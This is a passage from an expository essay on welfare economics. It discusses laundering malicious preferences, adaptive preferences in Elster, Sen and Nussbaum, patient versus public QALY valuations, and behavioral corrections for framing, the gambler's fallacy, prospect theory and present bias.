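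People might also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same, which Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance. For example, two religious groups might each gain 3 units from a ban on the other's festival and lose 10 from a ban on their own. Both do better if neither group's wish for a ban counts. Goodin allows the agreement to be implicit or even hypothetical. However, a group that never expects to need tolerance has no such reason to agree, and the residents in the evening-class example may be in this position. Goodin concedes that only moral principle can explain why people accept rules protecting a permanent minority.

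A more personal ground is that people have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A man who envies his sister's success may wish that he didn't, so a planner who ignores the envy does what the man would want. The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to be rid of envy should not defeat strong envy. Goodin replies that the wish is tied to the man's self-image and self-respect, and he also mentions a distinction between what people value and what merely moves them to act. The argument doesn't cover a sadist who has no wish to change. A second-order preference can also be worse than the preference it opposes. A prison guard may pity the inmates and wish he were harder, and by the same reasoning the planner should ignore his pity.

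Goodin extends this idea to second-order preferences that people have not acknowledged but that follow from their other preferences. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a driver fully understands the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt. The driver's plans all depend on staying alive and healthy, so they imply a preference for wearing one. Goodin then applies this reasoning to sadism, drawing on Jon Elster's account of Hegel's master and slave. A master wants recognition from the slave, but recognition from someone he treats as a thing is worthless, just as a country would gain nothing from diplomatic recognition by its own colony. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. If public policy degraded the man to the level of a dog, the sadist would lose that extra pleasure.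 His wish to humiliate people therefore implies a preference that public policy respect their dignity, whatever he says he wants.

The argument about the sadist is ingenious, but it probably fails. It assumes that he needs his victim to have social standing, and somebody who simply enjoys causing pain does not. Even a sadist who does need this can want the law to honor human dignity in general but make an exception for his own victims. His implied preference is a reason to keep the general rule, but not to ignore the pleasure he takes in breaking it. The argument is even less useful against people who want a minority gone, since they don't need anyone to respect the people they are trying to expel.

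Goodin's last ground is the reason for adding up preferences in the first place. If officials respect people's choices because they respect people's dignity, they have no reason to respect a choice to degrade someone. He cites Harsanyi's argument from sympathy as another example. This ground does cover the unashamed sadist, because it doesn't rely on anything else the sadist wants. But it depends on why one adds up preferences. Hare's reason was to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, and on that basis a strong cruel interest might count as much as any other. Chang notes that Harsanyi himself, in 1953, had derived utilitarianism from the choices of self-interested people who do not know their own position in society. Such people would have to consider that they might turn out to be either the sadist or the victim, and it is not clear that they would exclude the sadist's pleasure.

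### What citizens leave out for themselves

Goodin also argues that citizens launder many of their own preferences when they make decisions together. Some selfish reasons are hard to state in public, and people who think of themselves as citizens want to act like citizens. A single vote rarely changes the result, so selfish voters have little reason to turn out. Those who vote because it feels right are more likely to express their moral views.

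Goodin cites several observations in support of this. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they cared more about the good of the community as their meetings went on. American voters seemed to reward politicians more for improvements in the national economy than for improvements in their own finances. People also vote for projects that will pay off only after their deaths. A purely selfish person would have a reason to discount the future because of the risk of dying, which Goodin puts at about 0.4 percent a year for a 40-year-old American and 2.15 percent for an Indian of the same age, using mid-century death rates.

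This evidence suggests that people become less selfish when they decide together, but malice is a different problem. The villagers may have set aside a wish for a road past their own house, whereas a voter who sincerely believes that some groups deserve less can present that belief as concern for the community. Goodin calls this "principled malevolence" and accepts that citizens will not filter it out themselves.

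For these remaining preferences, Goodin proposes changing the rules of legislative debate. The British House of Commons already bans disrespectful use of the monarch's name, and members of the US Congress may not disparage a state or personally abuse one another. He would extend this protection to citizens and groups outside the chamber, so nobody could justify a bill on racist grounds during debate. He admits that legislators could still pass the bill and boast of their motives elsewhere, but he thinks the rule would still protect people's self-respect, because symbols and gestures matter a great deal to dignity.

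The rule might well have this effect, but it is hardly an input filter, because Goodin expressly allows representatives' votes to reflect everything their constituents want. In the evening-class example, council members would speak more politely but still bar the newcomers. Ronald Dworkin doubted that legislators could ignore their constituents' external preferences and still win reelection, and he noted that a vote does not show which kind of preference is behind it. He therefore favored rights against the kinds of decisions that external preferences are likely to produce, such as bans on unpopular speech or sexual relationships. These rights are output filters, though he defended them as a way to keep certain inputs from deciding the result.

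### When ignoring malice leaves everyone worse off

Completely excluding suspect preferences can also produce a result that nobody wants. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, calls welfare "unauthorized" when it comes from sources such as malice or meddling. A person's "reconstructed" welfare is their full welfare without the unauthorized part.

In his example, Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. He likes disco and opera equally, but he also enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes. Maria likes only disco, but she enjoys making Robert listen to opera and, even more, to jazz, which neither of them likes.

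| | Reconstructed: Robert | Reconstructed: Maria | Full: Robert | Full: Maria | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 60 | 0 | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Jazz | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

If only reconstructed welfare counts, disco is chosen, although Robert and Maria would both be better off with opera. If full welfare counts, jazz is chosen, and Robert ends up worse off than with disco because Maria's meddlesome preferences are counted. Vallentyne looks for a compromise. He first finds the options that would be acceptable if unauthorized welfare did not count, here only disco. He then rejects any option that gives somebody less full welfare than every one of these options does, a condition he calls No Worsening. This eliminates jazz, which gives Robert 50 instead of the 60 he gets from disco. Among the remaining options, he chooses the one with the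 most full welfare, which is opera.

No Worsening would protect the newcomers in the evening-class example, because shared classes win if malice does not count and both alternatives are worse for the newcomers. But the condition can also block a large benefit to many people to spare one person a small loss. Vallentyne replies that the lost benefit comes from malice or something similar, and that in real life it is almost always possible to compensate the person who would lose.

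However, compensation would also make segregation acceptable. Suppose each resident pays the newcomers the equivalent of 0.7 units in return for separate classes. The newcomers receive 14 units in total, or 3.5 each, which brings each of them to 5.5. Each resident keeps 5.3. Everyone has more than the 5 units they would get from shared classes, so No Worsening allows separation, which also has the higher total. Goodin could object that the council is officially approving contempt. Vallentyne can answer that the newcomers' totals already include any humiliation they feel and that they are still better off. They disagree about whether respect for people requires more than leaving them no worse off by their own ranking.

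Chang reaches a similar compromise by setting aside principles of fairness whenever everyone prefers another outcome. Both proposals still need a standard for deciding which satisfactions are suspect, and Vallentyne assumes that a moral theory will supply it.

### Where the standard comes from

The main objection to laundering is that this standard is a moral judgment that doesn't come from the preferences. *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, an essay on Ronald Dworkin's argument, objects that he departs from the utilitarian tradition by treating some forms of utility as more right than others. Chang accepts that a theory with such a filter is no longer utilitarian or even welfarist, since the source of satisfaction matters as well as the amount.

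Goodin answers that the problem arises because economists have reduced preferences to bare rankings. Facts about why people want something, and what else they want, are still facts about their preferences, so using them does not mean abandoning preferences as the standard. He therefore considers the retreat from utility to rights premature.

This answer only partly succeeds. A planner who knows that a wish comes from malice still needs a reason to ignore it. Sometimes the person's other preferences provide one, as with the brother who is ashamed of his envy. The unashamed sadist's other preferences provide no such reason, so the planner has to appeal to goodwill or human dignity instead. Goodin admits that more thorough laundering may require ideals that go beyond what people want.

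Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, say that no convincing method of laundering has emerged, because it is hard to identify the "dirt." They propose testing whether a person's own tastes and values are consistent. Their example is Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. If everyone shared his taste in babysitters and the law reflected it, the result would be the immigration he opposes. Bob fails the test, but he could pass it by either firing the babysitter or changing his politics, and the test does not determine which he should do. A sadist who openly favors cruelty might also pass. In their worked applications, Gravel and colleagues also assume that people care only about their own share, which excludes malice.

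## Preferences shaped by poor circumstances

A woman may stop wanting an education because she never had the chance to get one. Neither correcting errors nor excluding malicious preferences solves this problem. If a government takes her preference at face value, it can use that preference to justify not building a school, even though she lost interest in education because there was no school.

### The fox and the grapes

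In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, the social theorist Jon Elster explains how adaptive preferences form, using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies giving them to someone else.

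Elster thinks people form adaptive preferences without intending to. Having many wants that one can't satisfy is hard to live with, and losing some of them relieves the tension. He contrasts this with character planning, which Stoic and Buddhist philosophers advised. Character planners understand why they are frustrated and deliberately set out to want different things, acting on a second-order preference.

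Elster illustrates the difference with a man who misses a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief that Harsanyi's conditions could correct. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having anyway, which is an adaptive preference. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the free time that a less prestigious job allows, which is character planning. The adaptive preference need not involve any factual mistake, because he may know exactly what the top job pays and involves, and reason correctly from what he now wants.

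An economist who sees only that somebody has settled for an attainable career can't tell whether this is adaptation or character planning. Elster offers two clues. People whose preferences adapt usually belittle what is out of reach, while character planners try to appreciate what they have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so that people want even less than they could get. In most cases, though, he thinks the economist has to find out how the preference formed.

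### When the options change

Elster also tentatively proposes a test for autonomous preferences, which compares a person's preferences when different options are available. He says that someone with autonomous preferences never strictly prefers x to y under one set of options and strictly prefers y to x under another. But a strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference.

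In Elster's example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. This reversal fails the test. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would admire his Stoic self-mastery.

Suppose a school opens near the woman who had no interest in education. If she preferred housework to studying before and now prefers studying, her earlier preference was probably adaptive. But she might also have changed her mind because a month of lessons taught her what studying is like. Elster distinguishes the two by asking what would happen if the change were undone. If the school closed, she should keep her new preference if she had learned something, but lose it if she had merely adapted. He admits that this test is imperfect,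 since addictions can also outlast the circumstances that caused them.

If she still prefers housework when she knows she is free to study, Elster concludes that necessity has not shaped her preference, though other pressures may have. This conclusion seems hasty, because after thirty years her preference may persist even if necessity first shaped it. The government also can't rely on this test, because it must decide whether to build the school before it can see how she reacts.

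### Contentment among deprived people

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argues that someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill is not doing well, even if religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made them content. He argues that people whom society has treated badly often lack the courage to desire what others confidently desire. They may still value those things, even if they have stopped hoping for them or learned to be happy without them. If so, an official who asks people how satisfied they are, or how strongly they want something, may not find out what they think is worth having.

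This matters most when an official compares people's welfare. A laborer who wants little and gets it may report as much satisfaction as a landowner who wants a great deal and gets it. If the official judges welfare by reported satisfaction, the laborer appears to need no help.

Satisfaction can even fall as opportunities improve. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a study that found more frustration about promotion in the services where soldiers had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton suggested that frequent promotions had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster adds another possibility, that better chances released soldiers from adaptive preferences. If Merton is right, the frustration rests on a false belief and an economist might discount it, whereas on Elster's explanation the soldiers have made no mistake. Elster concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate,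 because people who badly want something easily come to expect it.

He then considers what this means for judging the Industrial Revolution if it raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. The invented numbers below, which follow his assumptions, give total satisfaction under three ways of life.

| | Pre-industrial | Early industrial | Richer industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
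| With industrial wants | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Industrialization lowers people's satisfaction from 10 to 8, so somebody who adds up satisfaction has to call it a loss. Yet nobody with industrial wants would go back, because their satisfaction would fall to 4. An economist who uses only rankings can't say whether the change was a gain or a loss, because people prefer the old life when they have the old wants and the new life when they have the new ones. Elster thinks industrialization could still have been worthwhile, because a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He does not say how much satisfaction a given gain in autonomy is worth, and he admits that he can't define an autonomous want.

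### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks for a standard outside people's preferences and, like Sen, finds it in "capabilities," meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Sen is reluctant to say which capabilities matter most, but Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, defends a list of ten, derived from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She thinks a fully just society must guarantee each of them to every citizen up to a minimum level. By this standard, a woman whose husband beats her lacks something she is entitled to, whether or not she complains.

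In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum discusses several women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did not protest about her job at a brick kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to question it. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

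These cases differ more than they seem to. The women in Andhra Pradesh had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy, so Harsanyi could say that they lacked information. Jayamma knew what she earned and believed that she couldn't change it. She probably didn't prefer low pay, since she would presumably have accepted a raise. As Nussbaum describes her, she seems to have lacked the sense that anyone was wronging her. Nussbaum wonders whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse, and Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of the concept. An analyst should therefore first check whether somebody prefers a bad option or merely has nothing better to choose. If they have nothing better, even an economist who takes preferences at face value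 has reason to offer them better options.

The case of the woman with no interest in education is harder, because she would turn down the better option. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, reply to Sen that such cases call for a better account of welfare, with conditions of full information and possibly autonomy, and don't require giving up welfare as the standard. Full information won't help here, and Brandt's test would approve her indifference to school if it survived repeated reflection on the facts. The autonomy condition would therefore have to rule out her preference, which requires some view of which upbringings leave people free to form their own wants. Nussbaum's list provides something like this, but it relies on values that don't come from the woman's preferences.

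Nussbaum does give preferences a supporting role. She considers it relevant that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and would not choose to go back. This is some evidence in her favor, especially because the women now know both ways of life. But people may also adapt to their new circumstances. In the example of the Industrial Revolution, people with industrial wants would refuse to go back even though they were more satisfied before.

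### Whether discounting these preferences is an insult

Nussbaum reports that critics accuse feminists like her of brainwashing women who already have their own ideas of what is right. The accusation has some force, because adapting can be sensible. Jayamma would have gained little from being angry every day about wages she couldn't change. An official who treats her calm as a symptom of damage overlooks the possibility that she understood her situation and found a way to live with it.

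Nussbaum's main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A government can ensure that a woman is able to attend school or leave a violent husband without forcing her to do either. Nussbaum adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for basic liberties, so deferring to existing preferences may not serve democracy. Securing capabilities works well when a government can add an option and let the person refuse it. It is less useful when officials have to measure how good someone's present life is, because they must then decide whose judgment to use.

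### Patients or the public

Health agencies face this problem whenever they compare treatments. Many of them use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long people live with how good their health is. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In a common questionnaire called the EQ-5D, patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Agencies can then ask either patients or the general public to judge how good or bad the described health is.

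Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a "near-universal finding" that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D states. To see why this difference matters, suppose patients rate life with some condition at 0.8 and the public rates it at 0.6. The table compares a cure for the condition with a drug that prolongs life without relieving the condition. Each costs £60,000 and works for ten years.

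| | Patients' value (0.8) | Public's value (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 2 QALYs, £30,000 each | 4 QALYs, £15,000 each |
| Life-prolonging drug | 8 QALYs, £7,500 each | 6 QALYs, £10,000 each |

Using patients' values makes the cure look like poor value because patients have coped so well, which is the kind of result Sen worried about. The cure looks better if the public's values are used, but prolonging these patients' lives then looks less worthwhile, which they could reasonably find insulting.

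How much of the gap to discount depends on why patients give higher values than the public. In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles and found that both sides of the debate over whose values to use appeal to adaptation. Supporters of patients' values argue that the public fails to foresee it and concentrates on the shock of losing one's health, while supporters of the public's values think it distorts patients' answers.

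The review also quotes Menzel and colleagues, who distinguished several kinds of adaptation in 2002. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair exercise, and people with a disability often become more skilled at using the abilities they still have. These changes improve people's lives without lowering their standards, and most people without the disability know little about them. Other patients change their goals, or make their happiness depend only on what they think they can achieve. Only these last changes resemble Elster's adaptive preferences, and even they may be deliberate. Accepting a disability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what a patient says about living with it. If the aim is to correct errors, patients' values are better than the public's, because the public is guessing. The public's values look better only to the extent that patients have lowered their standards,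 and a single score does not show how much they have lowered them.

Official bodies differ on whose values to use. Helgesson and colleagues quote the Swedish benefits agency as preferring values from people who have the condition. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, uses values from the public. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the values should come from asking a representative sample of the UK population to make choices.

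In April 2026 NICE proposed replacing its existing values, from surveys in the early 1990s, with newer ones. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August. NICE had tested the new values on 39 past decisions. They increased the total QALYs for every treatment and for whatever it was compared with. The cost per QALY gained fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs but rose by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without prolonging life. These figures show how much the apparent value of a drug can depend on how bad survey respondents think a condition is. They don't measure the gap between patients and the public, because both sets of values come from the public.

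In its equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE expected the change to adversely and disproportionately affect some disabled people. It defended the new values as more accurately reflecting what society currently cares about. This is a good reason to replace thirty-year-old surveys, but it doesn't explain why NICE asks the public rather than patients. A common argument for asking the public is that it pays for health care through taxes or insurance. NICE's older guide, *The reference case*, described the choice of whose preferences to use as essentially a value judgment.

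## Estimating preferences with a model of the mistake

Patients' and the public's answers to a health agency's survey reflect mistakes in handling the questions as well as views about health. Some economists try to remove such mistakes by calculation. They assume that a person has a stable preference and that some process, such as inattention, distorts the person's choices. They estimate the preference and the distortion together from those choices, then work out what the person would choose without the distortion.

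Suppose, for example, that a theater sells tickets for $5 and adds a $2 fee on the last page of the checkout. Raising the price by $1 loses the theater 100 customers, but raising the fee by $1 loses it only 40. If customers care only about the total they pay, they must be partly overlooking the fee, treating each dollar of it as 40 cents. The ticket therefore seems to cost $5.80. If 1,000 people would take a free ticket and each dollar they notice puts off 100 of them, 420 people buy. Only 300 would buy if they noticed the full $7.

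Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, point out that such a calculation needs very little psychology, because the analyst assumes only that people ought to respond to a hidden dollar as they do to a visible one. More generally, an analyst who knows enough about how preferences lead to choices can infer the preferences from the choices. Most uses of this method require stronger assumptions.

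### Choices and frames

To infer preferences from choices, an analyst needs a record of the circumstances of each choice. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) represents a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. It defines a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot. The function c(A, f) gives the option the person picks from A in frame f.

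In one model, a person adds a bonus to the value of whichever option is the default. Suppose a customer values phone plan X at 10 and plan Y at 12, and the bonus is 3. She keeps X if X is the default, since 13 beats 12, and she keeps Y if Y is the default. These two choices show that the default affects her choice, but not which plan she prefers. If the analyst also sees her choose Y when neither plan is the default, the model implies that she prefers Y and keeps X only because of the bonus.

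Another of their models shows what can go wrong when the frame isn't recorded. Each person has an attention order, which is the order in which they notice options, and a preference order. They consider the first n options they notice and pick the one they like best. Suppose Anna and Ben are each choosing among three hotels.

| | Order of attention | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Grand, Park, Station | Station, Grand, Park |
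| Ben | Station, Grand, Park | Grand, Park, Station |

The Station is Anna's favorite and Ben's least favorite, but their choices follow the same pattern. Offered the Grand and the Park, each always picks the Grand. Offered the Station and either of the others, each sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. An analyst can't tell them apart from these choices without knowing n, the number of hotels each considered, because choices between two hotels reveal the attention order when n is 1 and the preference order when n is 2.

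This works because the attention order is fairly clearly not a taste. In other cases, someone has to decide whether a circumstance is part of the frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. Her identity affects which man the matchmaker picks, but it would be absurd to treat it as part of the frame, since a good match for one woman may be a bad match for another.

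Hunger is a less clear case. The Amsterdam employees who chose their snack late in the afternoon picked more chocolate. An analyst who thinks they cared only about the food will call the time of choosing a frame and look for a bias. But Bernheim and Taubinsky note that people could also care about when they order, in which case there may be no bias. They mention studies in which the weather affected decisions that had no immediate consequences, and they know of no objective reason to conclude that rain, rather than sunshine, biased those decisions.

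### Inferring a mistaken belief from a bet

Gambling on a fair coin avoids some of this difficulty, because the analyst can check a person's beliefs against known odds. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin discuss someone who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. They find it much more plausible that she believes tails is "due" after several heads, which is the gambler's fallacy, than that she enjoys betting on a change. They assume that she values money the same however the coin lands.

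Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) had already argued that, with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both people's preferences and their mistakes. Suppose Carla has just seen a coin land heads three times in a row. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if the next flip is tails and one that pays $10 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are red. This suggests she puts the chance of tails at 60%.

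Suppose she would pay up to $5.50 for the coin ticket. An analyst who assumes that she knows the odds will conclude that she likes risk, because the ticket pays only $5 on average. But she thinks it pays $6 on average, so she is slightly cautious. To correct her choice, the analyst keeps her caution and replaces 60% with 50%. The result should match what she would pay for a ticket on an urn with 50 red balls. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the correction as a prediction of what the person would choose if the odds were easy to see.

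The coin is an unusually favorable case because everyone agrees on the odds. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, explain the gambler's fallacy as a belief that the coin's bias changes to offset earlier flips. Their later paper, *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* (2026), defines this belief without assuming an objective random process. Economists can therefore study whether people expect reversals even where nobody knows the true odds. But an investor who expects a rising share price to fall is not necessarily wrong, and without the true odds, the analyst has no correct probability to substitute for the investor's.

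People can reason well and still hold a false belief. Dorst's *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* describes office workers who bet on whether a Prius or a Jeep will get the front parking spot each morning. Each car has a 50% chance every day, whatever happened before, but when one has won several days in a row, the workers expect the other to win. Dorst thinks people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability can do this too. The workers may not know that the outcomes are independent, and the habits of two drivers could easily produce some alternation. An analyst could still use the true odds to correct their bets, but would be adding information the workers lacked rather than correcting their reasoning.

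### Correcting a patient's answer

The same approach has a more serious use in medicine. Infante and colleagues describe a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier answers to a survey. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, propose a formula for correcting such answers when the patient can no longer be consulted about them.

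This method uses two theories. It accepts expected utility theory as the standard for good decisions. Under that theory, the value of an option is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). They also tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

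Suppose the patient once said that living with her condition was exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of full health and a 0.1 chance of death. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, her condition is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 under expected utility theory. A surgeon now offers her an operation with a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of death. The operation is worth only 0.80, so a surgeon who takes her answer at face value should not operate.

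The correction assumes that she took her condition as the reference point when she answered. Call its utility u. Full health would then be a gain of 1 − u and death a loss of u. Since she found the gamble exactly as good as her condition, the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u

Here p is the chance of full health, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion. Solving for u gives the formula:

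u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)]

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the weighting function w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ). Their median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. For this patient, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The 0.9 chance of full health has a weight of w⁺(0.9) = 0.712.
2. The 0.1 chance of death has a weight of w⁻(0.1) = 0.170.
3. Loss aversion raises the weight on death to 2.25 × 0.170 = 0.383.
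4. Her condition is therefore worth 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65.

The operation is still worth 0.80, so the surgeon should now operate.

This conclusion treats both loss aversion and probability weighting as errors. But the patient might think it right to care more about losing the life she has than about an equally large improvement in it. The surgeon should then correct only her probability weighting and leave her loss aversion in place. The operation then has a weighted gain of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.280 and a weighted loss of 2.25 × 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.293, so she would narrowly refuse it. The table shows the minimum chance of full health she would need to accept the operation under each way of correcting her answer.

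| What the surgeon corrects | Chance of full health required | Operate at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | No |
| Probability weighting only | 0.81 | No |
| Loss aversion only | 0.74 | Yes |
| Both | 0.65 | Yes |

The patient's answer is the same in every row, so the decision depends on which parameter the surgeon treats as an error. The case for correcting the probabilities is stronger than the case for correcting loss aversion. Somebody who treats a 10% risk as if it were 17% seems to have misjudged its size, and might change her answer if she were shown a hundred figures with ten of them marked. It is harder to name a fact that a loss-averse patient has overlooked.

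The surgeon also has to guess the reference point. If the patient compared everything with full health, then her condition and death were both losses, so loss aversion affects them equally and cancels out. This leaves u = 1 − w⁻(0.1) = 0.83, and the surgeon should then refuse to operate even after correcting for both distortions.

One way to test the correction is to ask about the same condition in several ways and check whether the corrected answers agree. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between two methods. One asked people what probability would make a gamble as good as a guaranteed outcome, and the other asked what guaranteed outcome would be as good as a given gamble.

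A broader test by Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had more mixed results. They used five methods to question 65 economics students at the University of Murcia in Spain about two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years, which gave ten pairs of methods to compare in each case. With expected utility and no correction, six to nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, four to seven did, and with the parameters that best fitted the study's own data, one to four did. Some of this last improvement was inevitable, because the researchers chose those parameters to make the methods agree as closely as possible.

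The fitted parameters also varied from case to case. If the surgeon put the median estimates for each of the six cases into the formula above, the value of the patient's condition would range from 0.74 to 0.88, and the operation would be the better choice at some of these values but not at others. The correction may still be better than treating the raw answer as undistorted, but it is too imprecise to settle a close decision about a particular patient.

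### $100 now or $120 next week

Economists also use this approach to correct for impatience. In the most common model, a person choosing at time t maximizes

u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

where u_t is the satisfaction the person gets at time t. The factor δ discounts each further period in the ordinary way. The factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. Many economists call this extra discount present bias.

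Suppose Dan has a β of 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore δ over periods of a week or a year, and suppose he enjoys money when it arrives and in proportion to the amount.

| Dan's choice | Value of $100 | Value of $120 | He chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $120 next week | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $100 |
| $100 in a year or $120 a week later | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | $120 |

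If Dan can reconsider when the year is up, he will change his mind and take the $100. An analyst can estimate β from the amount now that Dan considers as good as $100 next week, which is $70. To estimate δ, the analyst compares two future dates, because β then reduces both values by the same proportion and cancels out.

The analyst removes the bias by setting β to 1. The $120 then has the higher value in both cases. This is called the long-run view, and some economists use it to argue for taxes on tempting goods.

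### Whether to side with the long-run view

An advantage of the long-run view is that it matches Dan's own preference at almost every date. He prefers the $120 except when he can have the $100 immediately. Bernheim and Taubinsky give a similar example, in which Norma plans to order salad for lunch because it is healthier but orders pizza when lunchtime comes. If she had hoped to resist the pizza, siding with her plan seems to respect her own judgment.

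Bernheim describes a more formal argument, which treats a person as a series of selves, one for each moment. Suppose an analyst rejects any lifetime plan if some alternative might be better for every self. Choices show what each self wants for the present and future, but not how a later self feels about the past, so the analyst must allow that later selves might approve of whatever the first self wants. Under standard assumptions about saving and spending, the analyst then rejects every plan except those the first self likes best. If the first moment is short, these are nearly the same as the plans that are best on the long-run view, because the first self applies the same extra discount to everything after that moment.

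This argument gives the first self a lot of power only because nobody knows what the later selves think of the past. It also depends on how one divides a person into selves. Bernheim reports that the economist Geir Asheim assigned a self to each point in a decision tree instead of each date and reached very different conclusions about welfare.

A more basic objection is that the same choices fit other accounts of what Dan really wants. Perhaps he values each week at 0.7 of the week before. He should then take the $100 in both cases, and his mistake is to worry too much about the distant future, which leads him to wait for the $120 when both payments are a year away. This account predicts the same choices as the present-bias account but treats the opposite one as the mistake. Bernheim also mentions the possibility that a patient "planner" and an impulsive "doer" inside Dan bargain over each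 decision, and that β measures the planner's bargaining power. An analyst would then have to decide how much the doer's interests count.

We cannot decide between these accounts by collecting more data on Dan's choices, because the accounts all predict the same choices. Brain scans may not help either. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions of the brain. Bernheim points out that activity in one region could indicate temptation, but activity in the other could equally indicate excessive worry about the future. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn against the circular argument of identifying biased choices by their conflict with true preferences and then identifying true preferences from the choices that remain.

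Asking Norma whether she wants a restaurant to take pizza off the menu does not settle the matter. In the morning she may say yes because she is thinking about her health, and at noon no because she is hungry. Her answer may also depend on how she feels about choosing. She might feel guilty about ordering pizza when salad is available but enjoy it if somebody else orders it for her. Bernheim gives the example of a man who always divides a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, but none of his choices could reveal this, because he would feel responsible for the result of any choice he made.

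The case for the long-run view is stronger if there is evidence of a mistake besides the change of mind. If Norma forgets at lunchtime that pizza is bad for her blood pressure, her plan was better informed than her order. It is also stronger if she seeks help in sticking to her plan, as Jack the smoker does. But her plan could be the mistake if she made it after reading a false claim about the dangers of cheese. If she understands the consequences equally well both times, she may simply care more about health in the morning and more about pleasure at noon. Bernheim and Taubinsky would then count both choices, which leaves unclear whether salad or pizza is better for her.

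## Judging welfare only by choices that no frame reverses

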